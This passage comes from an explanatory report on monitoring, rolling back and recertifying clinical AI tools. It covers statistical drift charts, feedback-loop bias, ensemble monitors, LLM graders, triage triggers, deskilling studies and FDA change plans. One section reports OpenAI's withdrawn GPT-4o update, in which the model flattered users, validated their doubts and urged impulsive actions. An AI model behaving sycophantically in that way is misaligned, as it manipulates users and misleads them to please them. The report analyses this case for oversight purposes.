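For a hospital with 400 suitable patients a month, a limit of 3 means detection in about three weeks and a false alarm every eight or nine months. That false alarm rate seems acceptable if an alarm leads to an investigation, but not if it automatically shuts off a useful system. The hospital also has to choose how large an increase to look for. With the same weights and a limit of 3, a rise from 2% to 3% would take more than 600 cases to detect.

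### Repeated looks and small groups

Ordinary statistical tests run each month at the usual 5% significance level, which many hospitals would find more natural, have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Testing other measures as well increases that chance. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its limit already allows for checking after every patient. The designer can also set the total risk of a false alarm over a period. For example, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients.

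Harm to a small group of patients is much harder to detect. Suppose the harm rate doubles only in an ethnic group that makes up 5% of patients. The overall rate then rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, which the main chart is unlikely to detect. A separate chart for the group still needs about 290 cases to detect the change, but the hospital sees only 20 a month from that group, so detection takes more than 14 months.

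If the hospital keeps separate charts by ethnicity, age, sex, scanner and ward, it counts each patient five times, and false alarms come about five times as often. To return to one false alarm per 3,400 patients, staff would have to raise the limit on each chart to about 4.5. Detecting a doubling would then take about 470 cases, or nearly two years for the small group.

A hospital could pool data with other hospitals that use the same software, although their patients and equipment differ. It could also look for disparities using faster signals, such as the share of alerts that staff dismiss for each patient group. Feng and colleagues point out that a chart for one group helps only if that group overlaps with the affected group, which the hospital may not have thought of.

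### When treatment hides the evidence

These calculations assume that staff can tell whether the software was right. But when treatment prevents sepsis, correct alerts look false, as in the silent-trial example, and measured sensitivity is distorted too. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis under usual care, that the software flags 80 of them, and that early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those flagged. Only 60 patients then develop sepsis, 40 of whom were flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%.

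| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Sepsis cases, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |

The software prevented sepsis in 40 people, which lowered its measured sensitivity by 13 points to 67%. Measured sensitivity would also be 67% if the model had deteriorated until it flagged only 67 of the 100 and staff ignored every alert. Staff who see only this number cannot tell whether the software is preventing sepsis or getting worse at detecting it.

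A bad prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, the patient dies and the record counts the prediction as correct, so the model appears more accurate as it does more harm in this way.

Feng and colleagues, half of whom work at the FDA, studied how much this matters for detection. Their example is software that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, so that clinicians can book a follow-up appointment. If clinicians book one for most high-risk patients, few of the predicted readmissions happen and the software's positive predictive value looks too low. Patients without an appointment are mostly low-risk, so the software's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are.

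The researchers simulated twelve kinds of deterioration, each beginning at patient 500. A simple chart that ignored the appointments was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population's risk, partly because the performance it measured had already dropped when the software went live. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest. A hospital that relied on it would get false alarms and long delays, depending on who was affected.

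### Remedies and their cost

The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare the software's predictions with their outcomes under usual care. The better the alerts work, the more harm this does. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 patients in the group who develop sepsis. On the figures above, the alerts would have prevented 98 of those cases.

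Fybish and Susnjak consider such groups effective but ethically troubling in medicine. Chislett and colleagues' argument against withholding an accurate score is stronger here than in a silent trial, because the hospital may by now have good evidence that the alerts help. A group without alerts is easiest to defend while the benefit is uncertain, as it was at Penda. I don't see how a hospital could justify keeping one permanently for sepsis once it knew the alerts prevented half of the flagged cases.

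Other experimental methods have similar drawbacks. One that Fybish and Susnjak review can separate drift caused by the model from other drift, but only if the software deliberately misclassifies some cases. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a more limited test, which uses a fixed number of interventions to give a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. Staff can repeat the test over time, and it would at least show whether they need to correct for this effect.

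The second remedy is to model the treatment instead of randomising it. Analysts estimate how likely each kind of patient was to get a follow-up appointment, then give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their kind. If only one in ten high-risk patients went home without an appointment, each of them counts ten times. This works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify. It also requires that, among every kind of patient, some got an appointment and some did not. Clinicians follow better software more consistently, which leaves fewer of these unusual cases.

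Feng and colleagues found a version that avoids the weights. It compares predicted risk with outcomes among patients who received the same treatment, and checks for overconfident predictions. In their simulations, it detected problems faster than the other methods that corrected for treatment, and it did about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones. Randomisation sometimes slowed detection, so withholding alerts from a group of patients may not bring enough benefit to outweigh the ethical objections. But the method still assumes that the record explains the clinicians' choices, and an alarm may mean only that the software's probabilities were poor from the start. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), shows that under certain conditions analysts can use only the patients who received standard care, without modelling the treatment.

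Even a correct estimate of sensitivity would not measure benefit. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes this point about software that repeatedly updates its prediction during a patient's stay. Old records contain no real alerts, so they cannot show how clinicians would have responded. An alert that comes ten minutes before the doctor would have noticed the problem anyway still counts as a success.

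The third remedy is to measure the process instead, such as the time from an alert to the first dose of antibiotics. Preventing sepsis doesn't distort this measure, and nobody has to go without alerts. Amusa and colleagues cite a surgical intensive care unit where the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 after alerts began to summon the whole team, although that study had no concurrent comparison group. But a ward could score perfectly by giving antibiotics to everyone the software flags, whether or not they need them, so staff should also count unnecessary courses. For most hospitals, combining these two measures with an occasional short randomised comparison where the benefit is in doubt seems more realistic than keeping a permanent group without alerts.

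### Should monitoring be a formal test?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that clinical monitoring is too often manual, occasional and prompted by complaints. They want hospitals to use statistical tests with known error rates, in two stages. The first test asks whether the patients or data have changed since release. If they have, the second asks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital chose in advance:

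$$M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} > \tau$$

Here *M* is a performance measure such as sensitivity. The tolerance matters because, with enough data, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. If performance has dropped too far, analysts look for the patients worst affected and collect more labels from them.

The researchers compare this with three rival approaches. Software that keeps retraining itself can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of labels and leaves no fixed version to inspect when something goes wrong. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which put a range of plausible answers around each prediction, tend to react only after those ranges have widened, and they don't identify the affected group.

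Dolin and colleagues make a good case for fixing the error rates and the tolerance beforehand, but their position paper does not test the scheme in a hospital. It also leaves the feedback problem for later work. In the sepsis example, with a tolerance of 10 points, their second test could indicate a performance failure when the software had simply prevented 40 cases. The scheme also depends on labels, which they acknowledge are expensive and slow to obtain. They suggest labelling the most informative cases or using substitutes such as billing codes, although substitutes can drift too.

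A 2024 review looked at the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 of the summaries (9%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release. This figure has been cited as the share of FDA-registered AI health tools that have a surveillance plan, but it covers only what the summaries report, and a maker may have a plan that its summary doesn't mention. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a draft that the FDA issued in 2025 says that makers should have such a plan.

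### Five models checking a sixth

Labels are scarce partly because a radiologist has to read each scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor designed to run without labels. It monitors commercial software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Hospitals can't inspect how such software works, so the monitor uses only the scan and the software's final answer.

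The monitor consists of five models that the team trained separately to detect bleeds, using 18,370 scans from a public collection. It counts how many of them agree with the commercial software. If all five agree, the radiologist can have more confidence in the answer. Confidence counts as low if the software reports a bleed and two or fewer models agree, or if it reports no bleed and all five disagree.

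The team tested this on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, of which 1,315 showed bleeding:

| | Commercial software right | Commercial software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The monitor gave correct reassurance on about half of the scans. But the software was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of these (nearly a quarter) all five models agreed with the wrong answer. The published counts imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds the software had missed. Fang and colleagues recognise that this could give doctors false confidence. The missed bleeds were mostly very faint, so models trained on similar scans are likely to miss the same ones.

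The value of the warnings also depends on how common bleeding is. The researchers assumed that a radiologist would correctly re-read every low-confidence scan. For scans the software marked as bleeds, the gain in accuracy far outweighed the unnecessary re-reading. For scans marked clear, the warnings were worthwhile only when 30% of patients had a bleed. The hospital's rate was about 35% among inpatients but only 6.5% in the emergency department, so warnings about missed bleeds would be least useful there.

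No radiologist used the monitor in this study, so its effect on care is unknown. The team's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the monitor's performance varied by sex, age and race, and that each new task needs its own labelled training data. The team suggests that policymakers consider requiring AI makers to provide monitoring. A hospital could also track average agreement over time, without labels, as an early sign of drift, but the team has not yet tested this.

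### What a radiology department can do

The Royal College of Radiologists wants each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to keep an inventory of its AI software. British regulations already require this inventory for software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans using ionising radiation, and it must include the current version and the year it was installed. Without this record, staff could not connect a jump in the flag rate with an update. The college divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the software as intended), process (whether it processes all the right scans promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).

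Its worked example is an audit of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The department runs the audit first while the software's output is hidden and again once the software is live. In the simple version, staff compare every X-ray the software flagged over a set period with the radiologist's report. They also check whether emergency doctors had already spotted the collapse before the report arrived. This takes little labour but measures only the predictive value of a flag, because nobody looks at the X-rays the software did not flag.

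In the fuller version, a text-search program finds every report that mentions a collapsed lung, and an expert reviews each disagreement between report and software. From the hidden phase, the department can work out how much the software could add:

$$\text{enhanced detection rate} = \frac{\text{collapsed lungs that only the software caught}}{\text{all confirmed collapsed lungs}}$$

If the software and the radiologist disagree on 3% of cases in one audit and 8% in the next, the college suggests reviewing the disagreements and temporarily watching all results for collapsed lungs more closely. It gives no sample size for this example. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be chance, but with 300 in each, a rise from 9 to 24 would be hard to dismiss. The college leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department, so a small department may react to chance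 variation.

Like the Stanford monitor, the audit misses shared errors. If the radiologist and the software both miss a collapsed lung, they agree and the expert never sees the image. A department could find some of these cases by having an expert read a small random sample of the X-rays that both had passed, or by searching for patients who came back within a few days.

### Language models, and models that grade them

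Monitoring is less developed for large language models. The radiologists' guidance does not cover them, and Dolin and colleagues limit their scheme to models that make predictions. Dolin and colleagues mention that a language model's instructions can change, that the same question can produce different answers, and that the model can invent facts. There is also often no single right answer to compare the output with. Penda's reviewing doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

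One shortcut is to have a second language model grade the first one's output, since it can read every note. Penda's "left in red" rate was a similar measure, except that the model was checking clinicians' notes. The rate could not reveal mistakes that the model failed to recognise. A grader from another company might share fewer of the model's blind spots, but the Stanford results give reason not to assume that separately trained models make different mistakes.

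A hospital can correct a grader's average by having doctors read a random sample of the same notes. Fybish and Susnjak describe the general method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many model predictions. Suppose the grader finds errors in 6% of 10,000 notes. Doctors read 300 of these and find errors in 8%, while the grader found errors in 5% of the same 300. The grader's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the notes is 6 + 3 = 9%.

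The saving in doctors' time may be small. If the doctors and the grader disagree on 5% of the sampled notes, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the doctors' 300 readings alone. Doctors would have to read about 430 notes to reach 2.6 points without the grader. The correction also goes out of date when the maker updates the grader, and the error rate may then seem to change even though the clinical system has not. To catch this, the hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that doctors have already judged and rerun the grader on them after every update.

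## Switching back: triggers, fallbacks and what cannot be undone

When a monitoring chart crosses its limit, the hospital has to be able to go back to working as it did before. A website company can do this in minutes by sending visitors to the old version. It is harder for hospitals, because by then staff have changed how they work and doctors have already treated patients based on the AI's output.

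### What makes a release reversible

The hospital needs to know exactly which version it is running and keep a working copy of the previous one. A version includes the thresholds, any written instructions and the connection to the records system as well as the model, and restoring only the model may create a combination that nobody has tested. Fixing all of these in place is called pinning.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for updating robots' skills that keeps every earlier version in a registry. Before an update goes live, software checks whether the old version would still load, whether the fallback would still work and whether the monitor could still detect known signs of failure. An update that does badly on these checks goes live only under tighter conditions. Hospitals could do the same. For example, an update might store blood results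 in a format that the old version cannot read, and staff should find that out before they install it.

Someone also has to test switching back. Qin and colleagues did so in a computer simulation of a robot handling objects. When a new version went wrong after release, switching back succeeded in only 79.8% of cases, even without complications such as shift changes. That percentage won't carry over to hospital software, but it is a good reason to practise. A hospital can turn a tool off for an hour on a quiet morning and time how long the output takes to disappear from every screen, phone and printed list.

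Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the tool off. If only a committee that meets monthly can make that decision, a faulty tool may stay on for weeks after evidence of the fault emerges. At night, the right person is probably the nurse or doctor in charge rather than the head of IT. An outside authority can also force a stop, as California did when it suspended the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023.

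The fallback needs people as well as a procedure. Suppose that a nurse takes 5 minutes to assess an arriving patient with a printed chart and 3 minutes with software. If 15 people arrive in a busy hour, one nurse using the software can assess them in 45 minutes, so the hospital moves its second triage nurse elsewhere. When the software stops, the remaining nurse needs 75 minutes to assess 15 people. The queue grows by three patients an hour, and after a four-hour evening rush 12 people are waiting to be assessed. The hospital therefore needs a second nurse whom it can call back within minutes.

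Switching off the software protects only later patients. To find those already affected, the hospital needs a log of the software version, the input data, the output and whether anyone saw it. Suppose faulty triage software ran for nine days in a department with 1,000 patients a week, or about 1,290 people in total. Engineers can run the repaired version on the same data and compare the answers. If 60 answers differ, a doctor reads those 60 records and phones anyone who may still be in danger. Without the stored data, the hospital has to check all 1,290 patients or wait for those who were injured to return.

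### Removal, silence or restriction

Qin and colleagues distinguish three ways of reversing a release. Hard rollback removes the new version at once. Soft demotion returns it to testing or to shadow running, where it no longer controls anything. Profile demotion keeps it working, but only in lower-risk settings.

Full removal makes sense when the software does damage just by running, for example by slowing down a hospital's records system or sending patient data to the wrong place. If the hospital suspects that the software has become less accurate, returning it to silent running is usually better, because the hospital can then see whether a repair works. The hospital again needs a plan for what to do when the hidden output points to a danger.

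Restricting software preserves its benefit where it still works. If X-ray software goes wrong only on images from one new machine, the department can exclude that machine's images. But staff have to know about the limit. In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, a radiographer expected an alert about a child from software that worked only for adults. An email to all staff would probably not have prevented that. It would be safer if the software itself displayed "not assessed" on every scan outside its limits.

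The robot simulation also gives a rough idea of how much the checks reduce task completion. Robots that installed every update immediately completed 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% for robots whose updates went through the checks. By the sixth and last round of updates, the rate of unsafe releases had reached 60% without the checks and was still zero with them. The researchers had deliberately planted some of the faults, so the comparison shows that the checks catch the kinds of fault their designers had in mind.

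### Triggers for a triage tool

In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) say laboratories should decide in advance when a problem should go to someone senior and what the software should do when it fails. The table shows such a plan for an invented tool in an emergency department with 1,000 patients a week. The tool reads the vital signs and the nurse's notes and suggests "urgent" or "can wait", and the nurse decides. It normally marks 25% of patients urgent. A severe miss is a patient whom the tool marked "can wait" and who needed intensive care within 24 hours. The silent trial had an average of 1.5 severe misses a week.

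| Step | What sets it off | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 4 or 5 severe misses in a week, or fewer than 21% or more than 29% of patients marked urgent, or nurses overruling more than 12% of suggestions (usually 8%) | Safety officer, within 2 days | Nothing yet; a doctor reads the record of every severe miss |
| Restrict | 6 severe misses in a week, or an investigation still open after 7 days | Safety officer, the same day | Nurses assess everyone with the printed chart; the tool can raise a patient's priority but not lower it |
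| Stop | 7 or more severe misses in a week, or one death that a doctor links to the tool's suggestion, or no output for 10 minutes, or any version other than the approved one | Nurse in charge or safety officer, at once | The output disappears from every screen; a second nurse joins triage |
| Restart | After an outage or a wrong version: the approved version is back and gives its old answers on 200 stored cases. After harm: engineers have fixed the cause, and 4 weeks of silent running bring no more than 9 severe misses | Safety officer and senior doctor together | Restricted use for 4 weeks, then normal use |

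If the tool is working normally, chance alone will produce four or more severe misses in about one week in 15, and seven or more about once in 20 years. If the true rate doubled to three a week, an investigation would begin within about three weeks on average. But only one week in 12 would reach the limit of six, so an unfinished investigation also leads to restriction. A running total like the one in the monitoring section would make better use of the same counts, though a weekly number is easier for a ward to follow.

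The restart test can miss a failed repair. A properly repaired tool would pass about 92% of the time, but a tool that still missed twice as many patients as before would pass about one time in four. The four weeks of restricted use give the hospital another chance to notice that the tool is still missing too many patients.

One person can stop the tool, but restarting it takes two people. This is because a late stop may lead to a death, while an unnecessary one usually only slows triage for some hours. These harms are closer in size when the tool prevents deaths, since patients lose its help while it is off. A hospital took that risk when it paused its sepsis alerts during the pandemic.

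### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a reversal, although it comes from the company that made the mistake. It concerns ChatGPT, a consumer product, not a medical one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

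Before the release, the company's tests on fixed sets of questions "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release check for it, and it released the update because of the users' reaction.

Comparing models by user ratings could hardly have caught this fault, because people often prefer a model that agrees with them, so ratings could improve as the fault got worse. OpenAI thinks that such ratings also helped cause the fault, because the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses as an extra training signal. It suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately did the damage in combination.

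The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came more than three days after the release began, and the reversal was complete after about five.

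Unlike most hospitals, OpenAI ran the model itself, still had the previous version and could remotely change what every user saw. Most of the delay came before the rollback began. OpenAI now promises to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is the testers' judgement and the user comparisons look good. A hospital could adopt a similar rule, so that an experienced nurse's unease delays the next stage until someone has investigated.

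### Injuries, records and habits

OpenAI describes no attempt to find people who had acted on the sycophantic advice. In a hospital, this search would be the most urgent task, because restoring the old version does not help a patient who has already been harmed.

False entries in the medical record also remain after a tool is removed. Suppose a note-drafting tool wrongly records a penicillin allergy. The hospital removes the tool, but the family doctor has already copied the entry and another hospital has imported it. Two years later, the patient has a serious infection and gets a second-choice antibiotic because of the false entry. Other software may also read the entry, and a developer may train the next model on it. To correct the error, the hospital needs to know which entries came from the tool and where copies went. It should mark the entry as wrong instead of deleting it, because a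 doctor may have acted on it and the record has to show why.

Staff also rearrange their work around a tool they trust. In the English prostate project, pathologists at two hospitals ordered fewer extra stains when they used the software. If a laboratory cut its staining capacity to match the lower demand, it could not return to its earlier volume on the day the software stopped.

### Do skills fade?

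Most of the direct evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence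 interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without the software. But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were rushing.

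Other results in the same study make a large loss of skill less likely. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Chance could explain that gap, but so could later patients having fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves.

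*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than this study. The review calls the result an early signal, because a before-and-after comparison in one country over a few months cannot rule out seasonal changes or a different mix of patients.

A Norwegian trial more closely resembled the situation after a rollback. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

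| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, but a modest loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors may have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

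Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is removed. This is mildly reassuring about the months after a rollback, but neither study measured the first few days, when staff used to a prompt have to work without one.

If the Polish result is real, it also casts doubt on regular days without AI as a remedy for deskilling. The Polish doctors had such days throughout, and their detection rate fell on those days. A hospital could still use them to measure whether its fallback works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

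The effect may also depend on the kind of tool. Polyp software marks a spot, while Penda's tool gave written reasons. Penda's clinicians seemed to retain some of what they learned from it.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

A hospital can prepare for all of this and still lose a tool because the supplier withdraws it. Many products that use a large language model send every request to a model on the supplier's computers, so the hospital has no copy. Penda could not have kept GPT-4o if OpenAI had withdrawn it.

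Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Retirement dates can differ on cloud platforms, so Anthropic advises customers there to check the dates instead of relying on an email. The customer will often be the firm that built the hospital's software, so the hospital needs a contract that requires the firm to pass on the notice.

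Suppliers retire models because keeping them available is costly and complicated, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a hospital cannot use a model that is only stored in the company's archive.

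Sixty days is long enough for a silent trial of a replacement if the condition is common and results come quickly, but far too short if the condition is rare. While both models are still running, there is a shorter check. The hospital gives both the same cases. On a yes-or-no question, two models that agree are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference between their error rates:

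$$\text{new error rate} - \text{old error rate} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *b* the number that only the new model got wrong and *c* the number that only the old model got wrong. Suppose two triage models disagree on 200 of 5,000 patients, and doctors find the new model wrong in 80 of these cases and the old one wrong in 120. The new model then makes 40 fewer errors, or 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of about 28 errors either way. The doctors had to judge only 200 cases instead of 5,000. They should still count missed urgent patients separately, because a model can make fewer errors overall while missing more urgent patients.

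Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. It gave no advance notice of the update that made the model sycophantic because it expected the change to be subtle. Some suppliers offer business customers a dated version that stays the same. If a supplier does not, a hospital can rerun stored cases every day and treat unexpected changes in the answers as a change of version.

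In the worst case, a model is withdrawn without notice. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). After the Commerce Department lifted the controls (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), access returned on 1 July. The models were three days old when they were suspended, so few clinics can have depended on them. But a clinic that did would have had no model for 19 days unless it already had an approved alternative.

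One protection is an open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers for as long as it likes but must maintain itself. Another is a second supplier, whose model needs its own silent trial before anyone can rely on it. A small clinic may not be able to afford either, and then its only dependable fallback is staff who can work without the tool.

Hospitals also drop tools for more ordinary reasons than harm. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology chiefs at American health systems are abandoning AI tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. Triggers based only on harm would not flag a tool that nobody uses, so a hospital should also set a minimum level of use below which it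 reconsiders the tool. When a feature of the records system replaces a separate product, staff may regard the change as a routine upgrade, but the feature is a new system for patients and needs its own safety case and silent trial.

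## Renewing the certificate: updates, change plans and regulators

An approval describes one version of a system at one time. If the maker later retrains the model, or the hospital replaces its scanner, the approval no longer describes the system in use. Even a routine update can change the results, as it did with the lung-nodule software described in the radiologists' guidance.

Approving every update from scratch would be slow. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) reports that FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. If each device changed once a year and every change needed its own application, the agency would receive more than six applications per working day, and patients would wait for fixes to known faults. Continuing certification therefore needs a quicker way to find out which parts of an old approval still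 hold.

### Tying each claim to a number

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases in 2015, which engineers keep revising while the system runs. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It uses safety performance indicators, borrowed from the driverless-car industry. Each indicator is a number measured during use to check whether one claim in the safety case still holds. When an indicator crosses its limit, software marks that claim, and every claim that rests on it, as unsupported. People then repair the argument or restrict the system. The paper's worked example is about a model's ability to help with hacking, so the method has yet to be tried in a hospital.

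The sepsis software at the invented Hospital A shows how it could work there:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Staff open alerts in time | Alerts opened more than 15 minutes after the measurement | Eight in a week |
| Only adult wards use the software | Alerts about patients under 18 | One |
| The hospital runs the version it tested | Version code on each alert | Any other code |
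| Few patients develop sepsis without a warning | Patients treated for sepsis with no earlier alert | More than the silent trial led staff to expect |

Eight late alerts reopen the first claim and the claim above it, that the software is acceptably safe on the six wards. They don't affect the evidence about accuracy, so the hospital can repeat its drill without repeating the silent trial. An unfamiliar version code is much more serious, because nearly all the evidence came from tests of the old version.

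An indicator can test only a claim that somebody wrote down. Some claims also have no quick indicator. For example, a claim that Penda's tool does not hide patients' risk of diabetes is hard to check quickly because the harm would take years to appear. The hospital can set an expiry date for the evidence behind such a claim, so that it reviews the claim again on that date even if no indicator has changed.

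### A gate that runs by itself

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference, Zhao proposes automating the release decision as well as the bookkeeping. Software teams may release a new model every week or every day, too often for anyone to rewrite a safety case by hand. Under Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework (CAF), a program checks the evidence for each release against a written policy and returns "go" or "no-go".

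The evidence consists of small records in a standard format. Each one names a safety property, describes it in words, and gives the measurement, the result, the test conditions and a link to the proof. The proof includes a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. This prevents anyone from attaching an old test result to a newer model unnoticed.

Other rules combine the records. In Zhao's illustration, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and someone adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%. The program takes the average, weighted by the number of documents:

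$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

A claim can also depend on other claims. For example, the system counts as "truthful" only if its documents are accurate enough and its search component finds the right ones. When one part changes, the program rechecks only the records that depend on that part, which keeps the checks quick.

After release, a monitoring program tests a sample of 1,000 live answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy is to alert the engineers at 3% and return automatically to the previous version above 4%, so the system switches back.

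### What the program can and cannot judge

A program is better than a committee at checking that the version in use is the one that passed the tests, that no test is missing and that every result clears its limit. It can run at any hour, and launch deadlines don't affect its results. But its checks are only as good as its rules, and some of Zhao's rules are less cautious than they look.

Users get the average accuracy of 92% only if their questions are spread evenly over the documents. If the 2,000 new documents are about children's doses and half of the questions are too, accuracy falls to 87.5%. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote, the pair could be given the lower of their two robustness scores, so that 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But the pair's score could be lower than that if it succeeds only when both models are right. If the models never fail on the same case, both are right in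 only 40% of cases.

The thresholds also need a sample size. With 1,000 answers and a true error rate of 2%, the measured rate will reach 3% or more by chance in about one sample in 50. With only 100 answers, that happens in about one sample in three, and roughly one in 20 exceeds 4%, which triggers a rollback of a system that is working normally. An unnecessary rollback at night in a hospital would change what nurses see on their screens without warning.

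A program can't detect when the list of tests is incomplete. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, so an automatic gate using its tests would have passed the GPT-4o update that the company had to reverse. A record of test conditions might have caught the SickKids failure, in which the model received images in a new format, but only if somebody had thought to list file format as a condition.

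Zhao accepts that the method works best with measurable evidence. For judgements such as an ethical review, the policy can require a signed statement from a named expert and hold the release until it arrives. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the program can use the less favourable one or pass the question to a person. For clinical software, it is probably safest to let the program block a release by itself but never approve one without a person. This follows the triage plan above, where one person can stop the tool but two have to agree to restart it.

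### The American change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a cleared device normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is the main way to avoid this. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

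FDA's guidance divides a change plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance, and tell users about the update. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

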